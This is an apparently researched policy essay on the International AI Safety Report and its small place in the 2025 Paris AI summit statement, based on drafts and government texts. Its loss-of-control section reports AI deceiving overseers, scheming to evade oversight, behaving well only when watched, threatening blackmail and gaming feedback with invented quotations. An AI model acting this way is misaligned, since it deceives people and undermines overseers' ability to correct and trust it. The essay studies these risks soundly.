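# The limited role of the International AI Safety Report at the Paris summit

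## What governments commissioned and what the report found

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, assesses the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and which technical methods might limit that harm. Some thirty governments agreed to support it in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before a later summit in the same series opened in Paris. It was meant to give participants in Paris a common account of the science, including catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of very large harm from AI-aided weapons or cyber attacks, or from AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. How much the report could influence the summit depended partly on what governments had asked for and what the experts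 felt able to tell them.

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including heads of government, company executives, academics and campaigners. The first summit, at Bletchley, had drawn 29 governments and a handful of companies. The French organisers split the work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Trust in AI track covered safety and security, including the report. Bletchley had been a "safety" summit, and the change to "action" accompanied a broader agenda that included investment, jobs and energy use as well as risk.

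### The Bletchley commission

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government issued *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a chair's statement recording that the countries present would support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the term then used for the most capable general models. The writers were to review existing research on capabilities and risks and identify where more was needed. They were to do no new research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and promised to provide the secretariat, the staff who organise its production.

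Every country attending welcomed the idea, according to the UK government's summary. The list attached to the statement has 29 states and the European Union on it, including the United States, China, France and India. So France and India, which chaired the Paris summit, had backed the report on those terms fifteen months earlier.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in February 2024. They gave Bengio, the chair, the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. Each government could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which would meet at least twice, comment on drafts and advise the chair. If the panel could not agree, the chair decided, and a member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Governments could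 therefore see and dispute the text before publication, but they could not block it and did not have to adopt it. In that respect the arrangement differs from the one for the United Nations climate reports, which British officials named as their inspiration.

On publication day, a UK government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries". The report's disclaimer states that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. These statements are compatible, because a government could have asked for the report, named an expert and commented on the drafts, and still have arrived in Paris without being committed to any of the findings. The panel members did take on a modest duty to share and promote the findings in their own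 countries, according to the July 2025 version of the UK government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report*.

### Who wrote it

Ninety-six experts contributed (the press release rounded the number up to 100). Sören Mindermann, of Bengio's research institute Mila, was the scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, was the lead writer. Another 28 people made up the writing group. Views on catastrophic risk varied considerably among the writers and senior advisers. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers, have warned for years that people could lose control of AI. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are well-known sceptics of large claims about the technology. Agreement in such a mixed group carries some weight, and the range of views helps to explain why so many passages record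 a disagreement without resolving it.

The panel had 33 seats, for 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. New Zealand had joined since Bletchley. Some members were academics, such as India's Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Others worked for their governments, including Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI, and Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. Khan had been on the panel since the Biden administration, which left office nine days before the report came out.

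Bengio kept companies out of the first version to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full report, the secretariat took comments from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and from about twenty civil society groups. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) web page states categorically that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. It says the writers considered the comments and used them where they saw a need. Translations of the executive summary, including the French one, appeared on the page only on 18 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit had closed.

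Mila, Bengio's institute, looked forward to a "global handbook on AI safety" in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The report's mandate ruled out advice, which is an unusual omission for a handbook. The closest the experts came to advice was a list of questions on which, they wrote, researchers broadly agreed that progress would help. These included how fast capabilities will advance and how to measure that reliably, which risk thresholds should trigger countermeasures, and how governments can best get the information about AI models that matters for public safety. A summit could have turned any of these questions into a work programme, or ignored them all, without going against the text.

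### The interim report of May 2024

Bengio's group had about six months to produce a first version for the next summit, in Seoul. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out on 17 May 2024 and had 75 contributors. In *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, Murad Hemmadi (2024) called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review", a fair description of the method.

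The interim report's findings on catastrophic risk were mild. The experts saw no strong evidence that existing AI systems made biological weapons easier to obtain. The few available studies gave no clear sign that a model helped malicious users more than an internet search would. The experts did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little scientific work on them. In cyber security, models could manage narrow tasks, such as breaking into a badly protected website, but failed at attacks that required planning over many steps. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, but they did not agree about future systems. The UK government's press release for the interim report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, emphasised that experts disagreed about how likely extreme risks were and how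 capable AI already was.

Even so, one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used his right to a printed objection. He called the report's tone "excessively negative" and said it could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's influence on them. This concern was about the report's influence rather than the accuracy of its findings. He also asked for future versions to cover human rights assessments and regulatory options.

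One sentence in the interim conclusion also comes close to recommending a policy, which was outside the mandate. The experts wrote that because the effects of AI could be profound and progress might stay rapid, the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to seek consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

### What the final report treated as shown

Eight months later Bengio and colleagues sorted the harms from general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, by the state of the evidence. They described scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy as "already well established". Evidence was "gradually emerging" for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, loss of control, and large effects on the labour market. Experts interpreted the emerging evidence very differently,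 with some thinking these harms were decades off and others thinking AI could do damage on the scale of whole societies within a few years.

All the catastrophic risks are on the "emerging" list, but the evidence for them differs. In biology and cyber security, researchers had measured what models could do, but it was uncertain whether a good test score would lead to real harm. Experts agreed that existing systems could not cause loss of control, but they were uncertain about systems that nobody had yet built. A government could therefore accept all the measurements and still dismiss the forecasts.

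Much of the measured progress came from a single model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and several of the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They are now history: by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These were the main before-and-after results available to the governments that came to Paris:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
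|---|---|---|
| Questions about releasing a biological weapon | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% (o1) |
| Laboratory instructions preferred to those of experts with a PhD | 55% (GPT-4) | 80% (o1) |
| Finding flaws in software from a US government AI security contest | 21% (GPT-4o) | 79% (o1) |
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 10% (Claude 3 Opus) | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI's hacking exercises at high-school level | 20% | 43% |

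### Biological and chemical weapons

The assessment changed most between the two versions in biology. GPT-4, from 2023, could answer 60 to 75% of questions relevant to biological weapons, but when researchers compared plans made with a range of models against plans made with the internet alone, they found no significant improvement. They did find a significant improvement with o1. OpenAI's evaluators rated its plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and found details in them that they could not find online. OpenAI concluded that the model could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its own rating of the risk from "low" to "medium".

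That finding concerns plans, and people who already have expertise. OpenAI had not tested how useful o1 was to novices. Nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instruction, so the seriousness of this risk remained, as Bengio and colleagues put it, "an area of substantial debate". They set out the stages between an idea and a weapon: planning, getting materials, designing, building and testing, producing in quantity, and releasing. AI could help at each stage, but state weapons programmes with money and trained staff had failed at the late ones, and a well-written plan does not give people laboratory skills. One model scored 100% on simulated mass production and 80% on simulated delivery, but the details of those tests were not available, so the experts could not tell how well they matched the practical difficulties. The o1 model also tended to leave out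 safety information, such as a warning that an experiment would produce an explosive substance along the way.

Other evidence concerned AI built for science. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, correctly predicted how proteins bind to small molecules in 90% of cases, compared with 42% for the previous best method. Such predictions can help people design medicines and, in principle, poisons. Another tool, EVEscape, predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. This could help vaccine makers prepare, or help someone design a virus that evades existing immunity. In research settings, scientists had already used tools meant to make chemicals less toxic to design more toxic ones. Safeguards are difficult to design because the helpful and harmful outputs overlap heavily, sometimes completely, so filters have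 little basis for telling them apart. One study found that some software for screening synthetic DNA orders missed many dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, but that an update could raise detection to around 97%.

The experts gave no probability of an attack, and could hardly have done so. Much of the relevant research is classified, the danger of the weapons and the treaties against them rule out many direct tests, and studies disagreed on who counts as a "novice" or an "expert". The experts concluded that recent advances made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This is weaker than a prediction but much stronger than what they had written in May 2024. They also reported that some experts believed engineered diseases could be far worse than natural ones, but did not adopt this as a finding. They judged nuclear and radiological weapons a lesser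 concern, mainly because the materials are so hard to get.

### Cyber attack

Some of the evidence on cybersecurity came from outside the laboratory. State-backed hacking groups had reportedly used general-purpose AI to translate technical papers, study known weaknesses, write scripts and look for ways to escape detection. Google's Big Sleep system helped defenders by helping to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then fixed. Teams in a US government contest had built systems that found, exploited and fixed flaws in real open-source projects without human help.

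The models' abilities in cybersecurity also had clear limits. On their own, models could not solve security exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. With better tools, or with one model advising another, they performed about as well as people who had about 35 minutes per task. OpenAI rated o1 "low-risk" in cybersecurity, and Google reported that Gemini 1.5 did no better than its predecessors on Google's own exercises, except on simple offensive tasks. Searching source code for mistakes is also easier than breaking into an unfamiliar network, where an attacker has to explore, change tactics and get every character right. No published system had carried out a real intrusion by itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore described the risks as "growing but currently limited" and, in principle, at least partly manageable.

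The International AI Safety Report could not determine whether AI would give attackers or defenders the advantage in cybersecurity. Attackers would gain it if AI automated the work of attack without automating the matching defence, or if they had access to the best systems and some defenders did not. The second condition is easy to imagine. Hospitals have small security budgets and a mix of old equipment, and the operators of electricity substations are cautious about new technology for good reasons. Attackers don't have these constraints. There is also a great deal of old code that no AI tool has checked, and repairs take time. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, systems remained exposed for weeks although a fix existed.

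Test scores could overstate or understate a model's ability. The exercise or its solution may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. Or the model may narrowly fail and score zero, even though a person with moderate experience could have completed the task from that point. With scores rising quickly, the experts again found it difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term.

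### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues used "loss of control" for hypothetical scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. This can happen passively, when people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise, or stop checking systems because they seem trustworthy. But most of the research concerns AI that actively works against oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

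The firmest finding in this part of the report is the experts' agreement that existing systems could not undermine human control. To do so, a system would need much greater capabilities, and the experts listed ten candidates, including long-term planning, deception, persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy itself. The system would also have to use those capabilities against people, either because somebody told it to or because of misalignment, a tendency to act in ways that neither the developers nor the users intended.

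The experts described the growth in capabilities relevant to loss of control as modest. A research organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI judged that it had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading oversight. Nobody knew which mix of abilities would be enough for loss of control, and the answer would depend on the safeguards around a system as well as on the system itself. The experts could not rule out that AI would acquire sufficient capabilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but they thought it unlikely if progress was slower. They also recorded that specialists disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, so the disagreement over loss of control is largely about how fast AI will advance.

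It is harder to study whether AI would use such abilities against people. Mild misalignment was already familiar. An early version of one chatbot had told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. Researchers had traced part of the problem to faulty feedback. In one experiment, people had to judge AI-written summaries in a hurry, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, and that included invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place. The system learned to go to that place, and it ignored the coin when they moved it.

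The evidence was mixed on whether more capable systems would have more of this trouble or less. People find it harder to judge work on complex tasks, and some studies suggested that stronger systems are better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback. But training on human feedback had considerably reduced offensive outputs, and AI tools were beginning to help people give better feedback. The most worrying possibility was a system that behaves well only while someone is watching, which the experts compared to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa when its owner is at home. Researchers had studied this mainly in artificial set-ups and could say little about how likely it was in practice.

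There is also a mathematical argument that a capable system that has picked up the wrong goal has a reason to escape oversight, almost whatever the goal is, because most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer who may interfere. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. The experts took this argument seriously but listed its weaknesses. Some of the key mathematical models assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, which is false. Many also rely on an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose AI model. The experts therefore did not conclude from the argument that systems are likely to try to escape oversight.

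The International AI Safety Report did not resolve the disagreement among experts over loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the stakes were high. The report noted that several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. But it added that loss of control need not end in catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers had described the path from lost control to disaster "only in broad strokes".

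### The evidence dilemma and the chair's late note

Bengio and colleagues described the problem governments face in responding to these findings, which they called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The speed of the technology makes this choice harder, because some risks emerge suddenly. For example, students' use of AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread within a year. Waiting could do more harm in the case of loss of control, since the technical work needed to prevent it might take longer than the time left once the danger was clear.

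The experts mentioned some ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments were developing early warning systems and rules that require specific precautions when a test shows a specific danger. Other schemes required developers to provide evidence that a model was safe before releasing it. But they also noted that companies know far more about their systems than governments do and often share little of it, and that competition between firms and between countries pushes both to give safety less attention.

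The dilemma does not point to a particular policy, so politicians could quote the report accurately in support of either stricter rules or fewer rules. They could cite the danger of waiting for the former and the danger of acting on guesses for the latter. The experts did not choose between these positions because their mandate forbade it.

The writers finalized the text on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and beat many human experts on some of them. In a chair's note added at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He also cited R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in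 January 2025, as a sign that such systems were becoming cheaper to run.

The note left the findings unchanged, but in it Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Footnotes in the key findings and in the chapters on cyber attack and on biological and chemical weapons refer back to this warning. He wrote that the o3 results could have "profound implications" for the risks, and that the same abilities could help with protection. There was not yet any evidence of the model's real-world effects, or any that confirmed or ruled out major new dangers. He called for research on what these advances meant for safety as an urgent priority for "the coming weeks and months", a period that began with the Paris summit.

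## What the drafts and final text of the Paris statement show

On 11 February 2025, thirteen days after the International AI Safety Report came out, the French president's office, the Élysée, released the common position of the governments in Paris, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement is not binding and consists of six numbered paragraphs and a list of signatories. It does not name or describe the report, although governments had commissioned the report to inform this summit. The report may have reached the drafters too late, somebody may have objected to the subject, or the hosts may have had other priorities. Two earlier versions of the statement are public, along with European Union papers that date several stages of the drafting, and they make some of these explanations less likely than others.

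### The six paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the signatories said they aimed to advance the public interest, narrow digital divides and speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They called the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift", the closest they came to the report's concern with the pace of progress. They also named science as one of three principles behind their actions, but did not refer to any particular scientific source. Paragraph 2 is about inequality between countries and help for developing ones.

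Paragraph 3, the longest, begins by listing existing international work on AI, including UN General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on digital cooperation), UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, and the work of the OECD, the EU, the G7 and others. The report would have fitted easily in this list, since the UN, the EU and the OECD all had seats on its Expert Advisory Panel. The paragraph then lists six priorities and the summit's concrete results: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

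In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories called for "a global reflection" on a list of subjects that begins with safety and ends with intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the planned UN Panel, which had no members yet and had published nothing. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which some thirty governments had already backed and received.

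Only paragraph 5, which has 69 words, is mainly about safety. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, "note" is weaker than "welcome" or "endorse" and commits nobody to anything. They also pledged to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and an ethics forum in Thailand.

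The word "risk" occurs once in the text, in the phrase about information integrity. The text does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

Most of the phrases on safety have some counterpart in the report, but they also have older sources. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" was in the title of a US executive order mentioned in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Ministers used the phrase again in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Concern about deceptive content and calls for transparency go back at least to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

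| Wording in the Paris statement | Nearest subject in the report | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (paragraphs 2 and 3) | No particular finding | US executive order of 2023; Seoul ministers |
| "impacts of AI in the job market" (paragraph 3) | Large effects on the labour market | The summit's own track on the future of work |
| "questions of safety" (paragraph 4) | No particular finding | Bletchley Declaration |
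| "advancing Trust and Safety" (paragraph 5) | Technical methods for limiting harm, in general | The summit's own Trust in AI track |
| "voluntary commitments" (paragraph 5) | Company rules that tie precautions to test results | Company promises made in Seoul |
| "risks of AI to information integrity" (paragraph 5) | Fake content and the manipulation of opinion | Bletchley Declaration |
| "work on AI transparency" (paragraph 5) | How little developers tell governments | Bletchley Declaration |

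The statement matches the report most closely on jobs, where the signatories agreed to collect more evidence through observatories. The report's list of emerging risks also included hacking, biological attack and loss of control, but the statement did not provide for observatories on these.

The report also covers subjects well outside catastrophic risk, including market concentration, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, environmental effects and copyright. The Paris statement touches on all of them. It has much in common with the parts of the report that overlapped with the French agenda anyway, but almost nothing with the parts on catastrophic risk.

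A footnote restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, but this cannot explain why the statement does not mention weapons. The drafters described the restriction as the approach of previous summits too, and governments at those summits mentioned weapons.

### How governments described severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on 1 November 2023, has a full paragraph on the most capable AI models. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These are the three catastrophic risks that Bengio's group later assessed. The governments said they were concerned because nobody fully understood what the models could do,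 and they called a better understanding "especially urgent".

Twenty-two of those 28 countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The list does not include Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom or the United States. The 22 governments that signed both texts had therefore accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

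Neither the Paris statement nor the Bletchley Declaration names the report. Governments agreed to support it the day after the Bletchley Declaration, and the British hosts recorded that agreement in separate documents. Leaving the report out of a leaders' statement is therefore not in itself a snub. But at Bletchley, governments committed themselves to "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which was the report's purpose, and the Paris statement contains no equivalent commitment.

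The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three texts produced at Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annex on 21 May, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. France was a party to the annex, which is entirely about cooperation on the science of AI safety and is reproduced in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). France and India both signed the ministers' statement, but China did not.

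The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the ministers' concern about severe risks, such as AI that helps "non-state actors" to make or acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that could "evade human oversight". In a passage quoted in *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, governments also agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. The British hosts led their press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this agreement.

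Governments had promised proposals on thresholds in time for the Paris summit, and thresholds were also among the report's open questions. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for them and no new date for the proposals.

Bengio also presented the interim report in Seoul (Torchio, 2025, *The Paris Summit*). The ministers' language was much stronger than the interim findings, which gave little cause for alarm about existing systems. The two are consistent, because the ministers were describing what AI might become able to do. But the sequence from Bletchley to Paris is odd, because the state of the evidence did not drive the wording of these texts. Governments used the word "catastrophic" before the experts had started work. They kept strong language when the first findings were mild, then dropped it when the evidence on biology had become more worrying.

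### The drafts, line by line

The EU had to agree its position in advance, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the main dates. On 2 December 2024, member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate. Their officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments. On 4 February the Commission submitted what it called the final version, revised to reflect those comments.

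On 5 February, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union asked member states to vote yes or no on the statement by noon the next day (Council of the European Union, *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It extended the deadline twice, the second time to noon on 7 February (Council of the European Union, *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Erklärung*, 2025). By 19:09 on 6 February, every delegation had voted in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Italy added a statement reserving its position on the public-interest AI platform for lack of details, but no delegation attached a statement about safety.

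In the week before the summit, Transformer published in full a draft of the statement that had been leaked to it. The draft is dated 30 January, the day after the International AI Safety Report came out. A later version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), went to EU delegations on 7 February.

| Passage | Leaked draft, dated 30 January | Council copy, 7 February | Final text, 11 February |
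|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Third sentence of paragraph 4 | Takes note of discussions in international forums | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as the leaked draft |
| Paragraph 5, on safety | Same as the final text | Same as the final text | 69 words |
| Footnotes | None in Transformer's copy | Civil uses only | Civil uses, founders of the AI platform, and a UN summit on the information society |
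| The report | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The UN Panel | Named | Named | Named |
| Catastrophic or existential risk | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The safety paragraph is identical in all three versions. If anyone proposed a stronger sentence on risk or a mention of the report after 30 January, none of these texts includes it.

The only substantive change is in paragraph 4. The leaked draft, which has the earliest date (30 January), already contains the sentence that the Élysée published, about "efforts and discussions related to international fora where AI governance is examined". The Council copy, dated 7 February, has the sentence on mapping instead. Going by the dates, the drafters replaced the sentence after 30 January and restored it after 7 February. Alternatively, the organisers and the EU may have worked from separate copies, and the Council's was out of date. Or the leaked draft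 may be newer than its date, because people often edit a document without changing the date at the top.

The mapping probably refers to a working group on governance chaired by Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier wrote that the group met for seven months, with 29 states and a number of companies and other organisations, to draw up "a cartography of fields and needs of AI governance". The disputed sentence matters because of its timing, though it did not concern catastrophic risk. The Council's secretariat described the 7 February copy as having only "a minor update in the title". If that is right, all 27 EU governments voted for the mapping sentence on 6 February and the organisers published a text without it five days later, so the wording was still open to change after the EU vote.

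There are other signs that the statement was still changing. The Élysée's list of signatories includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which appears on the Canadian copy. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported Macron as saying that countries could still sign in the hours after the summit.

These dates do not show when the safety paragraph was first written, since a draft dated 30 January may contain sentences from December. They also do not show whether an earlier version was stronger. The drafts of 14 and 21 January would, but neither the leak nor the Council's papers include their wording.

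### Whether the report came too late

The report's timing may partly explain its limited role in the statement. EU officials were discussing a draft fifteen days before the UK government published the report, and the Commission had a final version six days after publication. Civil servants who have a nearly finished text and 27 governments to satisfy do not usually reopen it in response to a long scientific document.

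The earlier history weakens this explanation. The drafters had the interim report from May 2024, more than eight months before the summit. Governments also had access to the full report before the public did, through their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who included France's national coordinator for AI. Although the officials who read the report may not have drafted the statement, and ministries are often bad at passing such things on, the report was hardly a surprise to the governments concerned.

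A sentence welcoming the report's publication would have taken very little time to write and required no view on biological weapons or anything else in the report. The drafters could have written one in December and left the date blank, as they did with the number of countries. They could also have added one later. Austria sent written comments on 31 January, two days after the report was published, according to the register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Commission revised the text after comments like these. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said on 10 February that his government was still "in negotiations", as City AM reported.

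The report's late publication might explain why the statement omits the newest findings, such as those on biology. It does not explain why the statement also omits the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul, or the risks that they had described in 2023 without a report.

### Whether the United States had the risks removed

Press reports during the summit gave a different explanation. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times on the first day. The United States had reportedly insisted that the statement not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster), AI's environmental effects, or the United Nations. Torchio repeated the three objections without giving a source.

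The drafts and final text do not fit this account well. The draft of 30 January already left out existential risk, so nobody had to delete it during the summit. That draft did mention the environment and the UN, and the final text still does, in its passages on energy use, the Global Digital Compact and the UN Panel. If the Americans made all three demands in February, the French made no concessions in response, because the January draft already met the only demand that the final text meets.

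The demand could have come before the leaked draft, which is dated ten days after the Trump administration took office on 20 January. The French might also have softened the text in advance because they expected US objections. Without the earlier January drafts, nobody can rule out either possibility. But drafters who wanted to please the new administration would be unlikely to put "inclusive and sustainable" in the title. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the administration's interest.

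Other reports on the American position do not mention existential risk at all:

- CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by a Washington think tank, reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.
- Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times article, cited an official who was present at the talks and who named the language on multilateralism.
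- Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a repost of a later Times article, reported that Washington had pushed for the removal of language on inclusive and sustainable AI.

The original report is still a plausible account of what the administration thought. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as quoted in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He was equally dismissive of what he called climate "catastrophism". An American negotiator could well have asked for the three omissions, but nothing in the drafts indicates that such a request changed anything.

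### The refusals to sign

The United States and Britain both declined to sign. American officials had objected to wording in the text, and available accounts of their reasons include no complaint that the summit neglected the science of risk.

Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement said too little. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". This is the only official objection on record that the statement contained too little about danger, and it came from the government that had commissioned the report. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the refusal could be read as a defence of what the Bletchley summit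 had begun.

That reading is possible but generous. The spokesperson did not mention the report, loss of control or biological weapons, and "national security" could cover many things. A person close to the British government also told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is a different complaint. Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The prime minister's spokesman denied this and told reporters that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the text.

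If neither timing nor American pressure explains why the risks are missing, the French hosts most likely left them out. France set the summit's agenda, and the safety paragraph was already in its final form before the reported American demands. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Organisers who held that view would have had their own reason to omit such risks, without foreign pressure.

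## How the French hosts and visiting leaders spoke about the science of AI risk

The host government welcomed the International AI Safety Report on the day it came out. In the UK government's press release of 29 January 2025, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital technology, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". She wrote that scientific research had to remain the main guide, praised Bengio and his colleagues, and said their work must be "perpetuated in the long term in the general interest".

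In wanting the work to continue, Chappaz, a French minister, was taking a position on an open question. Britain had promised to run the secretariat only until governments agreed on a long-term international home for the report, and had announced Bengio as chair only for 2025. The UK government's press release also promised that the report's insights would "inform crucial discussions" at the summit, but Chappaz did not comment on any particular finding.

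On 18 March 2025, Chappaz told French deputies that the summit had been an immense success, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Among its results she listed a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial €400 million, a coalition for sustainable AI, and €109 billion of private investment in France. She did not mention the report in her opening statement, which runs to several pages. She also said that European law should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. This view may partly explain why she left the report out, because it assesses what general-purpose models can do before anyone has chosen a use for them.

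### Science, solutions and standards

The organisers explained their approach to risk in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Under the Trust in AI track, they promised three kinds of public good, "science, solutions and standards". On science, they wrote that the Bletchley summit had "sparked an effort" to establish "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence". In the next sentence, they wrote that "the time has come" to develop open technical solutions that everyone can use and to work on common standards.

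The organisers did not name the report or Bengio in the press kit, but their description fits nothing else that governments commissioned at Bletchley. They gave the report credit by putting science first and counting it as a public good, but they assigned that science to an earlier summit and left Paris with the other two tasks. An "effort to establish" a consensus could mean one that was still going on, but the only further assessment they promised under this track was of AI's effect on the integrity of information.

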